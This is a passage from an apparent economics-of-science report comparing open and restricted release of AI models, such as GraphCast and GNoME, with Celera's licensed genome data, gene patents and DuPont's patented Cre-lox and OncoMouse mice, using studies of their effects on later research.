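Other scientists have used GraphCast for purposes that DeepMind is unlikely to have pursued. *MarsCast* (2026) adapts it to the atmosphere of Mars, and most of the training runs took only hours on one graphics processor. The University of Texas at Austin ran the model on weather from 1979 to 2024 and published the results. *GraphCast Skill and Systematic Biases in Indian Summer Monsoon Forecasts* (2026) uses four years of those results to look for errors in monsoon forecasts.

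All of this is follow-on research, but some of it would have happened without GraphCast. ERA5 was public, other groups were building weather models, and ECMWF and several of its member states now offer an open framework for making them. Frolov and colleagues expect NOAA's future models to use that framework. GraphCast's release probably helped the agencies start sooner, though it is hard to say how much sooner.

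### From non-commercial to open weights

Google DeepMind announced on 6 August 2026 that it was making its cyclone-forecasting model open source (*AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones*, 2026). Google now offers the weights of WeatherNext 2 and two earlier models on terms that allow commercial use. One of the earlier models, WeatherNext Graph, appears to be GraphCast under a new name. If so, its licence changed between February and early September 2026 while the model stayed the same.

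GraphCast's relicensing, like that of AlphaFold2's weights in 2022, could show whether the non-commercial condition had held companies back. GraphCast's restriction lasted more than two years, compared with about six months for AlphaFold2, so it had much longer to affect companies. But Google released WeatherNext 2 on the same open terms and recommends it for new projects. A company that had been waiting for permission to use GraphCast would now probably choose the newer model, and a study of GraphCast alone would not count that company.

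### A newer weather model with closed weights

Google launched WeatherNext 3 four weeks later. Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026) report in *WeatherNext 3* that the model makes a new forecast every hour, using recent satellite images as well as the standard weather analyses. Google offers the forecasts in its search, maps and cloud services (*Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model*, 2026). Two days after the launch, Google still listed only the three earlier models as available for download.

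Researchers can study WeatherNext forecasts without the weights. Anyone who credits the source may use the data for any purpose once the time a forecast describes is at least an hour in the past. A meteorologist can compare last month's predictions with what happened, but can't run the model on the weather of 1985, retrain it with a different penalty or adapt it to the Martian atmosphere. Google also forbids customers of its hosted models from using them or their forecasts to develop a competing product.

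It is too early to compare how much researchers have reused WeatherNext 3 and GraphCast, because GraphCast came out about three years earlier. A better comparison would count the research that used each model in its first two years. Even this would favour whichever model had fewer good rivals at the time, and GraphCast came out when AI weather forecasting was much newer.

Google DeepMind has meanwhile released some of the data it used. In November 2026, *PARDIG & SatWeave* introduced two open datasets covering several decades, one of rainfall and snowfall estimates and one of combined satellite images. Rasp and colleagues found that the precipitation estimates matched radar and rain gauges more closely than a widely used NASA product did. Rival developers can now train on both datasets, so a closed model can also contribute to later research through its training data.

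### GNoME's predicted materials

DeepMind took a similar approach to materials, publishing predictions but not the trained model. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) describes its system GNoME, which searches for new crystals that could be useful in batteries or electronics. It proposes crystals, for example by replacing elements in known ones, and a neural network estimates their energy. A slower physics calculation checks the best candidates, and the results become training data for the next round.

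A crystal counts as stable in these calculations if no mixture of other known compounds with the same elements has lower energy. GNoME found 2.2 million candidates that looked stable compared with previously known compounds. DeepMind published the roughly 380,000 that remained stable when also compared with one another. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of GNoME's structures, which is encouraging but equals only about 0.2% of the published list.

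The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined part of the list in a 2024 article in *Chemistry of Materials*. They found many minor variations on known materials and no strikingly new compounds, although they expected the full list to contain some. They also objected to calling the entries materials before anyone had shown they were useful. DeepMind stood by its paper and pointed out that scientists had already made hundreds of the predicted crystals.

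A related dispute shows that it can be hard to confirm a material is new even after it has been made. In 2023 researchers at A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, reported making 41 new compounds out of 58 targets, which they had chosen using public calculations and data from DeepMind. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the results and concluded that none of the compounds was new.

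Leeman and colleagues' main explanation was disorder. The calculations assume that each element has its own fixed positions in the crystal. In a real sample, similar elements often share positions at random, and the result may be a compound that chemists already know. They judged that this had probably happened in about two-thirds of the reported successes. The ordered and disordered versions can have similar X-ray patterns, so an automated analysis can easily confuse them.

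Before using a predicted material, a chemist therefore has to find a way to make it, confirm its structure and measure its properties. Because DeepMind published its list of predictions, critics could examine whether the materials were new, and any laboratory can test the candidates. But outsiders don't have the trained weights, so they can't run GNoME on compounds that DeepMind left out or retrain it to allow for disorder. DeepMind had released both the predictions and the model for AlphaFold2, so virologists could predict structures missing from the AlphaFold Database themselves.

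### A proof from an unreleased model

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946. He asked how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart when *n* points are placed on a flat surface. Nine points in a three-by-three grid with unit spacing, for example, give 12 such pairs. Erdős knew of arrangements in which the number of pairs grows slightly faster than *n*, and conjectured that none could do much better, meaning that for every positive ε the maximum stays below *n*^(1+ε) once *n* is large enough. The disproof shows that for some fixed positive ε, there are arbitrarily large sets of *n* points with more than *n*^(1+ε) pairs.

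Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, The Decoder reported that month. They didn't need the model, because anyone who can follow each step of a proof can confirm the result, whoever or whatever wrote it. Other mathematicians can immediately try to simplify the argument, find a larger ε or apply the same idea to other distance problems, whereas a chemist with a GNoME prediction still has to do the experiment.

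Keeping the model private still limits other mathematicians. They can't run it on related conjectures, and the proof doesn't show how many other problems the model failed to solve. Later papers that use the theorem would be evidence of the benefits of publishing the proof, but would give little indication of how much more mathematics people would have done with access to the model.

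## Celera's human genome data and the effect of its licence

Open and closed AI models are hard to compare because they differ in more than their release terms. The human genome allows a cleaner comparison of open and restricted release. In 2001 some gene sequences were free to everyone, while the company Celera offered others under a restrictive licence. By 2003 Celera's sequences were free too, so researchers can compare work on the same genes before and after the change.

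### The race to sequence the genome

A gene is a stretch of DNA, and sequencing it means working out the order of its chemical letters. Scientists use gene sequences to find the variants that cause disease and to develop tests for them.

The Human Genome Project, an international effort funded by governments and charities, began in 1990 and originally aimed to finish by 2005. At a meeting in Bermuda in 1996, its leaders agreed to post new human sequences online within 24 hours. *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) traces this rule to biologists who studied a nematode worm and had long shared unpublished data to catch errors and coordinate their work. The rule also addressed fears that gene patents would delay research.

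In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter announced that his new company, Celera, would sequence the human genome within three years and release data every three months. When a scientist from the public project objected to the delay, Venter replied that "quarterly is a lot closer to nightly than it is to never". *Realities of data sharing using the genome wars as case study* (Jasny, 2013), a history by the editor who handled Celera's paper at the journal *Science*, describes the exchange.

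Celera used the public project's data to help assemble its own version of the genome. Francis Collins, one of the project's leaders, called this a breach of scientific ethics, but the project had released the data without restrictions. DeepMind later benefited from the Protein Data Bank in much the same way.

Both groups published incomplete drafts in February 2001. Celera then stopped sequencing. The public project continued until April 2003, by which time it had sequenced every gene in Celera's draft.

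### Celera's terms

Celera relied on a contract because it had few other ways to protect its data. Most of its patent applications failed, and US copyright doesn't cover facts. The Supreme Court ruled in 1991 that a publisher could copy names and numbers from another's telephone directory. Without a contract, a rival could have copied Celera's sequences and sold them with its own software.

| User | Access | Main limits |
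|---|---|---|
| Academics, without paying | Limited downloads, or the whole genome on disc if a senior university official also signed | No redistribution |
| Academics, by subscription | $7,500 to $15,000 per laboratory | No redistribution |
| Companies, without paying | Basic research and checking the published results | No redistribution or commercial use |
| Companies, by subscription | $5 million to $15 million a year | No redistribution, and a negotiated licence for commercial discoveries |

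Accounts differ on what academics could do with their discoveries. Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, writes that anyone who wanted to use the data commercially had to negotiate a licence. But Jasny says academics could commercialise discoveries without owing Celera anything, and a news summary from the time, California Healthline's *Genome Data Will be Available Online*, says they could patent their findings and license them to companies. Perhaps the free agreement only stopped academics from selling the data itself. If so, any effect on academic research probably came more from inconvenience or uncertainty than from fees.

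Celera's terms resemble AlphaFold3's, which also let academics use the resource for free but not pass it on. But companies could buy access to Celera's data, whereas DeepMind doesn't sell access to AlphaFold3's weights. Celera's restrictions also had a known end, because the public project was due to sequence the same genes by 2003. Several drug companies subscribed anyway because, according to Venter, they didn't want to wait.

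The ban on redistribution kept Celera's data out of GenBank, the main public archive of DNA sequences. Biologists often use a program called BLAST to search the public archives for sequences similar to one they have just found. These searches would have missed a gene that only Celera had sequenced, and a biologist who didn't think to check Celera's site might never have learned of it. Readers could check Celera's paper, but they could not combine the data with other sequences and publish the result. The National Research Council's *Sharing Data and Software* (2003) called this "static" access.

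Under the terms announced in December 2000, academics could download up to a million letters of sequence, about the combined length of 60 typical genes, without signing an agreement. Some scientists cared about this limit much more than others. Ewan Birney of the European Bioinformatics Institute told Smaglik (2000) that the deal was "bad for bioinformatics, but palatable for single gene biology".

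### Celera's genes and other genes sequenced in 2001

To measure the effect of the licence, Williams followed research on 27,882 human genes until 2009. When Celera published its draft, 1,682 of them, about 6%, had been sequenced only by Celera. Her data on research came from OMIM, a catalogue of human genes and the traits or diseases linked to them, which cites the relevant papers. She also used a directory of laboratories that offer genetic tests. A laboratory can turn a finding into a test within weeks or months, so commercial use appears in tests much sooner than in new drugs.

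Her first comparison was between the Celera genes and 2,851 genes that the public project sequenced in 2001.

| Outcome by 2009 | Celera genes | Other genes sequenced in 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers per gene since 2001 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| At least a tentative link to a trait or disease | 40.1% | 56.3% |
| A well-established link | 4.6% | 7.3% |
| Used in a diagnostic test | 3.0% | 5.4% |

If the Celera genes had led to papers and diagnostic tests at the same rate as the other genes, scientists would have published nearly 1,500 more papers on them, and about 40 more of them would have had a diagnostic test.

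But the two groups of genes may have differed from the start. Part of the public project targeted medically important genes, such as the one behind Huntington's disease, so the genes left for Celera were probably less interesting on average. Chance also affected which genes ended up in each group, because both projects mostly sequenced DNA by breaking it into random pieces and reassembling them by computer.

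Williams counted earlier papers on each gene to check whether the Celera genes had already seemed less valuable than others. Scientists often studied a disease gene long before anyone sequenced it, so the count is a rough measure of how valuable a gene seemed. The Celera genes had fewer papers than other genes in every year from 1970 to 2000. Comparing them only with other genes sequenced in 2001 reduced the gap but did not remove it.

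When she adjusted for the earlier papers, the gap in later papers fell from 0.88 to 0.33 per gene, so more than 60% of the original gap reflected how much scientists had already studied the genes. The gap in diagnostic tests shrank less, from 2.3 percentage points to 1.4. She also adjusted for each gene's position on the genome, in case scientists had concentrated on regions rich in genes, but this made little difference.

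### What happened when the protection ended

Williams's second test compares each gene with itself over time. For papers, the model is:

papers on a gene in a year = gene effect + year effect + β × protected

Here "protected" is 1 while only Celera has the gene's sequence and 0 otherwise. As in Mohnen and Gans's model, the other two terms account for fixed differences between genes and changes that affect all genes. She estimated β at −0.11, meaning protection reduced the number of papers on a gene by about 0.11 a year.

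| Outcome | Shortfall after adjusting for earlier papers | Shortfall within the same gene |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 15% | 45% |
| At least a tentative link | 35% | 22% |
| A well-established link | 21% | No yearly data |
| Used in a diagnostic test | 23% | No yearly data |

The percentages are relative to the average gene. Williams summarises her results as a reduction of 20 to 30%, which is a fair middle value, but the estimates for papers fall both well above and well below that range. The result for diagnostic tests comes only from the first comparison, where selection is the biggest problem.

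The number of papers on a gene jumped in the first year after it became public and stayed at the higher level. If researchers had only been holding back finished work until the restrictions ended, the number would have risen briefly and then fallen.

The second test also has a weakness, because interest in a newly sequenced gene may build over its first few years as scientists learn what it does. Celera's genes were new in 2001, so research on them might have picked up in 2002 or 2003 even without a change in access.

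The third test avoids this problem by using only Celera's genes. The public project sequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and 635 in 2003. All had appeared in Celera's draft in 2001, and the number of earlier papers did not predict which ones the public project sequenced first. The two groups therefore differed mainly in whether the protection lasted one year or two.

In 2001, while Celera's terms covered both groups of genes, the two groups attracted about the same amount of research. Papers on the first group rose in 2002 and papers on the second in 2003, after which the groups received similar numbers each year. But the second group stayed about a year behind the first in the share of genes with at least a tentative link to a trait or disease through 2009, when the data ended.

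This is the best evidence that temporary restrictions can have lasting effects, but it is not very precise. The difference in papers in 2002 is only weakly significant, and the gap in links is clearly significant only in 2007 and 2008. The measure of links is also rather loose, because it counts any gene with an entry in OMIM. OMIM's editors may have found it easier to write an entry once a gene's sequence was in the public archives, so part of the gap may reflect how the catalogue grew rather than how much scientists knew.

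Williams also points out that researchers may have moved to other genes rather than doing less research overall. If 1,500 extra papers were spread over the other 26,200 genes, each gene would gain about 0.06 papers, too few to notice. Her tests therefore show that the licence steered research away from Celera's genes but, like the AlphaFold2 studies, they can't show how much the total amount of research changed.

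### Why companies didn't bargain their way around the licence

In theory, Celera's rights need not have prevented any worthwhile research. If a company had a profitable idea for using a gene, it and Celera could both gain by agreeing on a licence. Green and Scotchmer (1995) modelled such bargains in *On the Division of Profit in Sequential Innovation* and predicted that the two companies would sign a licence before the company with the idea invested in it.

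Suppose, with invented numbers, that the drug company Pfizer could spend $6 million to develop a genetic test that would bring in $10 million. Before paying Celera, Pfizer would make $4 million, so both companies would gain if Pfizer agreed beforehand to pay Celera $2 million for a licence. If Pfizer instead developed the test first, it would already have spent the $6 million when it asked for a licence. Celera could then hold out for half the revenue, $5 million, leaving Pfizer with a loss of $1 million. Pfizer would foresee this and insist on a licence before it started.

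In practice, companies often don't agree licences before a discovery is made. Williams cites a study which found that only 23% of licences in chemicals and pharmaceuticals were agreed in advance. Celera's agreements and her conversations with researchers suggested that Celera also usually negotiated after the discovery.

One possible reason is that Celera did not know what a project would cost. Suppose Pfizer's test would still bring in $10 million, but Celera thinks it equally likely to cost $3 million or $8 million. Pfizer would accept a fee just under $2 million in either case. It would accept a fee just under $7 million only if the test cost $3 million, but Celera does better by asking for that fee because it would earn nearly $3.5 million on average. If the test would in fact cost $8 million, Pfizer then drops it, even though it would have brought in $2 million more than it cost. The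 economist James Bessen showed in 2004 that negotiations can break down in this way.

Celera could have avoided negotiations by developing every test itself, but its scientists could not think of every use for the genes. An outsider with a good idea had to describe it to Celera to get a licence, and Celera, which was developing its own products, might have copied the idea.

Academics had less to negotiate, but the agreement may still have discouraged them. One scientist told Williams that she was unsure whether the ban on redistribution barred her from sharing the data with her own graduate students. During the biotechnology boom, many academics also hoped to commercialise their work and may have preferred genes without conditions.

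Companies expected the genes to be public by 2003, so some may have decided to wait. A large drug company could afford millions of dollars for a head start, but a small one planning a single test probably could not. Williams did not test which of these explanations mattered most. If waiting accounted for much of the effect, permanent restrictions might work differently, since users would have to pay, give up or build a substitute.

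### Granted and refused gene patents

Sampat and Williams (2015), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, a working paper that the *American Economic Review* published in 2019, found no sign that gene patents had a large effect on later research. This contrasts with the damage done by Celera's licence, although both gave a company exclusive rights to a gene.

Companies probably chose to patent genes that already looked promising, since scientists had published more about those genes before anyone patented them. That could explain why genetic tests use 13.6% of patented genes and 6.2% of the others, so the difference isn't good evidence that patents help research.

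To get a fairer comparison, Sampat and Williams looked only at the 15,524 genes claimed in patent applications filed from late November 2000 onwards. By 2010, applicants had obtained patents on 4,858 of these genes but not on the other 10,666. Before 2001, scientists had published similar numbers of papers on the two groups, and companies had run similar numbers of related clinical trials.

The groups stayed similar afterwards. Sampat and Williams conclude that their results generally rule out an effect larger than 5 to 15% in either direction. On average, 12% of genes were used in a diagnostic test. The share was 0.9 percentage points lower for patented genes, but this difference is only weakly significant.

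They also give narrower limits of about 2% for papers and trials, but these are easy to misread. They took the logarithm of the number of papers plus one, because most genes have no papers in a given year. If 10 genes in every 100 have one paper each and patents eliminate two of those papers, the number of papers falls by 20%, but the average logarithm falls by only 0.014, which looks like 1.4%. So the limits of 5 to 15% are a better guide.

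### Strict and lenient examiners

Genes whose patent applications succeeded might differ from those whose applications failed in ways that aren't visible in earlier papers. Sampat and Williams therefore ran a second test, which uses the fact that some patent examiners grant patents much more readily than others, even though all apply the same rules. In some parts of the patent office, a supervisor assigns applications by the last digit of the application number, so whether an applicant gets a lenient examiner is largely luck.

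Sampat and Williams measured how lenient patent examiners were, using about 14,000 applications that claimed DNA sequences. An examiner whose grant rate was 10 percentage points higher than a colleague's was about 9 points more likely to grant a given application. They then checked whether genes were studied less when the applications claiming them happened to go to lenient examiners.

This method needs a lot of data because an examiner's leniency changes the outcome for only some applications. If lenient examiners grant 40% of applications and strict ones 20%, a patent that cut research by 30% would make the two groups of genes differ by only about 6% (0.2 × 30%). The results again showed no large effect, but for diagnostic tests they rule out only falls of more than 42%. On its own, the second test does not rule out an effect as large as Celera's.

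Examiners are also not assigned entirely at random. Righi and Simcoe found that, across the whole patent office, some examiners specialise in particular technologies. Sampat and Williams got similar grant rates when they compared examiners only within narrow classes of technology. They also found almost no tendency for applications that looked stronger to go to lenient examiners. Specialisation is therefore unlikely to explain their result.

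### Why a licence might do more harm than a patent

Sampat and Williams think the most likely explanation is that patent applicants had to disclose their sequences. Every gene sequence claimed in the applications they studied went into GenBank and similar archives, whether or not the patent office granted the patent. Scientists could find a gene, study it and combine it with other data before they had to think about a licence. Celera's ban on redistribution made even this early work harder.

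The two studies therefore measured different things. Sampat and Williams compared genes with and without exclusive rights, all with public sequences. Williams's earlier study compared genes under both a restrictive contract and limited disclosure with genes under neither. If disclosure matters most, both results can be right.

Other evidence fits this account. Galasso and Schankerman found that when courts invalidated patents in the field that includes most gene patents, later inventors did not cite those patents more often. Invalidation removes the need for a licence but reveals nothing new. Researchers have found larger effects when access to research materials changed, as with DuPont's patented mice. But nobody has compared similar genes that differed only in disclosure, so the evidence for this explanation remains indirect.

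Gene patents may also have been too narrow to hinder research. The lawyer Christopher Holman argued that much research on patented genes would not infringe the claims, though John Doll, head of biotechnology examination at the US patent office, had written in 1998 that a gene patent covered every use of the gene. Courts heard few cases, so it is hard to know who was right. Companies sometimes found a way around the patents. Bristol-Myers said that patents had led it to abandon research on more than 50 cancer-related proteins, but it said so while announcing a deal for a method that let it study such proteins without infringing.

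If the patents were broad, licensing must have worked reasonably well. The patent applicant ran the clinical trial in only 0.1% of cases, so nearly all the trials would have needed a licence from someone else. Bargaining would then have worked better than it apparently did with Celera. Disclosure might have helped, since a company can study a public sequence and judge what a licence is worth before it reveals its plans.

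The comparison group could explain part of the contrast. Some genes in the refused group may have been covered by older patents, because the study counted only applications from late 2000 onwards. By the broader count, 7,975 genes had a patent, 3,117 more than in the main comparison. Even if all 3,117 were in the refused group, they would make up only 29% of it, and a true effect of 30% would appear as about 21%, still more than the study found. Uncertainty while applications were pending may also have discouraged research on both groups, which the comparison would miss.

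If disclosure is the main reason, a ban on sharing an AI model's weights would harm research more than a requirement to pay for commercial use. GraphCast's original terms would then have been less harmful than AlphaFold3's because they allowed people to publish adapted weights for non-commercial use, though both sets of terms excluded companies.

The difference also matters for patent law. In 2013 the US Supreme Court ruled that companies could not patent naturally occurring human genes, partly because such patents might "inhibit future innovation". Sampat and Williams warn that companies denied a patent may choose secrecy or a restrictive contract, as Celera had done, instead of giving their discoveries away.

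### Whether Celera sped up the sequencing

Williams estimated how much the licence reduced later research compared with free release of the same data. She did not estimate what would have happened without Celera, and she warns that its entry may have sped up the sequencing of the whole genome. Without Celera, the 1,682 genes might have had no published sequence in 2001 on any terms.

Soon after Celera's announcement, the public project moved its completion date from 2005 to 2003 and decided to publish a rough draft first. The Wellcome Trust, a British charity and one of the project's main funders, said it would double its spending. *The human genome as the common heritage of humanity* describes the new strategy as a response to Celera, which had threatened to make the public effort look unnecessary.

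If competition sped up sequencing even slightly, the benefit could have outweighed the harm from the licence. Celera's terms restricted 1,047 genes for about one year and 635 for about two, which adds up to roughly 2,300 years of restricted access across all these genes. If competition made all 27,882 genes public one month sooner, the total gain would be about the same (27,882 / 12 ≈ 2,300). The public project brought its deadline forward by two years, though better sequencing machines might have allowed some of that change even without competition.

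This benefit depended on a public rival that could respond. If Celera had been the only group sequencing the genome, it would have had less reason to hurry, and its restrictions would not have ended in 2003. One drawback of the race was that the public project had to sequence genes that Celera had already sequenced.

Williams suggests that a lump-sum payment might have been better than the licence. A government or charity could have bought the rights to Celera's genes and put the sequences in GenBank immediately. Celera would still have earned a return, and scientists would have avoided up to two years of restrictions. But the buyer would have had to agree a price with Celera, knowing that the public project would soon produce the same sequences for free.

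## DuPont's patented mice and the agreement that opened them

A government can also loosen restrictions by negotiating with the owner instead of buying the rights. In the late 1990s the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) negotiated an agreement with the chemical company DuPont, which controlled patents on two ways of engineering laboratory mice. Academics could then get those mice much more easily, while access to other engineered mice stayed the same.

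### Cre-lox and OncoMouse

Biologists study human diseases in mice because mice are genetically very similar to humans. Biologists once relied on mice with useful mutations that had arisen by chance, but in the 1980s they learned to change specific genes. The most common method, knock-out, disables a gene throughout the animal.

DuPont's scientists developed Cre-lox, which can disable a gene in a single tissue. Researchers breed a mouse that has short DNA sequences called lox sites on either side of the gene with a mouse that makes the enzyme Cre only in, say, the liver. In the offspring's liver cells, Cre cuts out the DNA between the lox sites. The gene keeps working everywhere else, which matters if a mouse can't survive without the gene.

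An OncoMouse carries an added gene that makes it prone to cancer. With some funding from DuPont, Philip Leder and a colleague at Harvard developed the method for making these mice, and Harvard licensed its patent exclusively to the company.

The patents covered mice that other people made with these methods. In 1994 Klaus Rajewsky's laboratory in Cologne engineered a mouse in which researchers could alter a gene in one type of cell at a chosen time. Rajewsky never thought of patenting the mouse and expected it to spread quickly. Instead, each time a colleague asked for it, he had to fill in a DuPont form that limited sharing, according to The Scientist's *Ongoing battle over transgenic mice*.

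### DuPont's terms for academics

*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009) describes DuPont's terms in the early 1990s. A university needed a licence to use either kind of mouse. It had to report to DuPont every year on the progress of its experiments, and its scientists could not freely exchange mice with colleagues. DuPont would also receive a share of the revenue from any commercial product that came out of the research.

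Very few universities signed. A laboratory could try to engineer its own mouse, but that took at least 18 months and might still infringe the patent. Many scientists ignored the rules. In 1992 the director of the Jackson Laboratory, a non-profit mouse supplier in Maine, announced that it would distribute OncoMice without a licence. Academics could therefore get an OncoMouse, at the risk of a lawsuit. Cre-lox mice were harder to get because no public supplier had them, and the scientists who made them often wanted to be co-authors in return for sharing.

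DuPont was unusually strict with academics. Companies rarely enforced such rights against them, according to BioCentury's *New model for academic licensing*. The University of Utah held the Knock-out patent but never enforced it against academics, and the Jackson Laboratory supplied Knock-out mice at roughly the cost of production.

### What the agreements changed

The Cre-lox agreement took effect in July 1998. In a separate deal, DuPont allowed the Jackson Laboratory to breed and distribute the mice, as Russo reports in *Technology Transfer Pact Could Be A Model for Future Agreements*. The OncoMouse agreement followed a year later, after four years of negotiation.

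| Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Non-commercial research | Costly licence and yearly reports | One-page form and a small fee for the mouse |
| Passing on a mouse received from NIH | Limited by DuPont's licence | Still needed DuPont's permission |
| Use by companies | Licence from DuPont | Licence and fee |

The fee and form appear in the American Economic Association's research summary, *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016). NIH's *Memorandum of understanding* (1998) also excluded work on plants and the creation of large collections of altered mouse stem cells. NIH's *Memorandum of Understanding* (1999) barred academics from using OncoMice to test compounds for a company.

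These limits still blocked some research. Lewis Chodosh, a cancer researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, wanted to test a company's approved cancer drug in mice he had engineered. He told The Vindicator, in *Cancer research clashes with commerce over mice*, that the company refused because it feared a patent dispute with DuPont.

The mice therefore remained restricted, but under much lighter terms. The later terms resemble those for AlphaFold3's weights, except that companies could buy a licence. Research on the mice can show the effect of easier academic access, but not the effect of also allowing commercial use.

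### Citations before and after

When scientists engineer a new mouse, they publish a paper describing it, and later users normally cite that paper. Murray and colleagues collected papers from 1987 to 1998 that described 2,171 mice. The agreements covered 130 of these (28 Cre-lox mice and 102 OncoMice). The rest, used for comparison, were 1,895 Knock-out mice and 146 mice with natural mutations. Murray and colleagues tracked citations to all the papers until 2006.

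Their model, in simplified form, is:

expected citations per year = exp(mouse effect + age effect + year effect + β × opened)

The age effect is needed because the number of citations a paper receives each year usually rises for a few years and then falls. "Opened" is 1 for the mice covered by an agreement, starting two calendar years after the agreement, because new research takes time to appear in print. A separate term covers the year of the agreement and the year after.

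They estimated β at 0.264, which corresponds to a 30% rise in citations to the opened mice relative to the others. The 95% confidence interval is about 15% to 47%. The rise was 22% in the first three years and 43% after that. Citations from 50 leading journals grew by 41%. Philippe Aghion restated the main estimates in *Économie de la science* (2016), a lecture he gave after the study was published.

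A 30% rise when restrictions end is equivalent to a 23% fall while they last (1 − 1/1.30 ≈ 0.23). The 23% figure is close to Williams's estimate for Celera's licence, although the two studies measure research differently.

Murray and colleagues allowed for the possibility that the opened mice were already gaining popularity, but found almost no separate trend before the agreements. Citations then rose by about 15% at first, and the gap grew by about 5% a year. With only 130 opened mice, however, the estimates for individual years are imprecise, so the study could have missed a modest earlier trend.

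Like the studies of AlphaFold2 and Celera, this one can't show whether the total amount of research rose. At their average citation rates, the opened mice would have received about 10,400 citations in the years after the agreements, about 2,400 of them extra. Even if all the extra citations came from scientists who would otherwise have used Knock-out mice, citations to Knock-out mice would have fallen by only about 1%, which would barely change the comparison. Murray and colleagues think scientists deterred by DuPont's terms did other projects, so some of the new research probably replaced other work.

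### Newcomers and new topics

The agreements brought in more new users than repeat users.

| Measure | All opened mice | Cre-lox | OncoMouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations by newcomers | 38% more | 65% more | 31% more |
| Citations by earlier users | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| New keywords | 26% more | 40% more | 21% more |
| Keywords seen before | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |

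A newcomer here is a last author, usually the head of the laboratory, who had not been the last author of an earlier paper citing the same mouse, even if they had worked with other OncoMice. Newcomers account for about three-quarters of citations in the whole sample, so one would expect them to write most of the extra papers anyway. However, their citations also grew significantly faster than those of earlier users. Citations from institutions new to a mouse rose by 27%, compared with 13% for other institutions.

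The database that indexes the papers assigns the keywords, so authors could not make their work look more varied by choosing unusual ones. Normally a mouse gets fewer new keywords as it ages, because scientists have already tried the obvious uses. For the opened mice, new keywords became more common again after 1999. Citations from journals that had never cited the mouse rose by 38%, while citations from other journals rose by 20%.

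More papers always bring some new keywords and journals. But if scientists had only done more of the same research, familiar keywords should have become more common too. The contrast between new and familiar keywords is weaker than it looks, because Murray and colleagues counted each keyword only once per mouse per year, which hides some of the growth in common ones.

They attribute the variety to academics' freedom to choose their own projects. Suppose 60% of scientists want to take the obvious next step in their own project and 40% would rather do something else. If open access lets a quarter of the second group find another laboratory's project that they want to advance, the share of scientists advancing a project rises from 60% to 70% (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25). A company gains less from open access because it can tell its scientists what to work on.

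### Why the two technologies differed

Citations rose by 47% for Cre-lox mice (confidence interval roughly 17% to 84%) and by 27% for OncoMice (roughly 13% to 42%), so the difference between the two could be due to chance. The increases differed more clearly by type of research. Citations to Cre-lox mice rose by 120% in basic research journals, with no change in applied ones. Citations to OncoMice rose by 57% in applied journals, with no significant change in basic ones.

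Murray and colleagues attribute this to the terms in place before the agreements. Scientists had struggled to get Cre-lox mice at all, so the first agreement let them begin basic studies. They could already get OncoMice from the Jackson Laboratory, but applied work was legally riskier because it was closer to a product DuPont might claim a share of. The OncoMouse agreement removed much of that risk for academics.

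This explanation is sensible and matches a prediction of their model. But the Cre-lox result depends on only 28 mice, so a few very popular ones could influence it heavily.

### Whether openness discouraged new mice

The published version of *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) found that the agreements did not reduce the creation of new engineered mice. This bears on the usual argument for exclusive rights, which is that people will invent less without them. The finding is valuable because good evidence on the question is rare. According to Jotwell, a website that reviews legal scholarship, Williams reviewed the research on patents and found "essentially no credible empirical evidence" on whether stronger rights encourage investment in research.

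In theory, openness can even increase an inventor's return. The 2009 paper models this with an equation that, in simplified form, is:

inventor's expected return = A × (V − ψ) − cost

V is the value of a successful use of the invention, ψ is the part of that value that openness transfers to the person who develops the use, and A is the chance that the inventor finds such a person. Suppose V is $10 million. Under strict terms, the inventor keeps all of it but has a 30% chance of finding a suitable partner, for an expected $3 million before costs. If openness transfers $2 million to the partner but raises the chance to 50%, the inventor has a 50% chance of receiving $8 million, for an expected $4 million. If openness raised the chance only to 35%, the expected amount would fall to $2.8 million, less than under strict terms.

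The finding about new mice doesn't test this trade-off for a company like DuPont, because most of the mice came from academic laboratories, which usually had grants and did not depend on DuPont's patent revenue. The agreements made the laboratories' work cheaper and legally safer, so one might have expected them to create more mice than before, rather than the same number. They did lose one reward, since colleagues who could order a Cre-lox mouse from the Jackson Laboratory no longer had to offer its maker co-authorship, but they evidently kept making new mice anyway.

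DuPont and Harvard had also invented the two methods years before the agreements, so the agreements could not have affected that investment. A company considering a new method in 2000 might have worried that NIH would press it for similar terms, but no one could tell from the number of new Cre-lox mice and OncoMice whether it dropped the project. DuPont kept its right to charge companies, which may have been worth much more than academic licences.

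Aghion and colleagues (2010), in *The Public and Private Sectors in the Process of Innovation*, looked more directly at companies and found no apparent change in their patents involving Cre-lox after the agreement. They had expected this, since the agreement was meant for public research. They compared yearly totals and did not formally test whether companies invested less.

The result is more relevant to academics who adapt a released AI model than to a company deciding whether to train one. It suggests that easier access won't stop academics from making new versions. It gives little reason to think that Isomorphic Labs would have built IsoDDE if it had expected to give the system away.

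### New research or freer acknowledgement

Some of the rise in citations may have come from scientists disclosing research they were already doing. Before the agreements, a scientist who used an OncoMouse without a licence had a reason not to mention it. Once that scientist could cite the mouse safely, citations would rise without any extra experiments.

If researchers became more open about using the mice, citations should rise almost immediately, while new research would take longer to appear. Citations to OncoMice were already 19% above the expected level in 1999 and 2000, but NIH signed the agreement in January 2000, so few papers based on newly permitted research could have appeared by then. More open acknowledgement might explain this early rise, as might growing interest in the mice before the agreement. For Cre-lox mice, the early rise was only 7% and not statistically significant,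 compared with 47% later. The Cre-lox result is therefore stronger evidence of new research, despite the small number of mice.

Acknowledgement alone also wouldn't explain why the effect kept growing for years, or why so many new topics appeared.

Another problem with citations would make the estimated effect too small. Papers that describe a mouse often report what a gene does, and other scientists may cite them for that finding without using the mouse. If half the citations were for such findings and the agreements didn't affect them, a 30% rise in all citations would mean a 60% rise in citations from scientists who used the mice.

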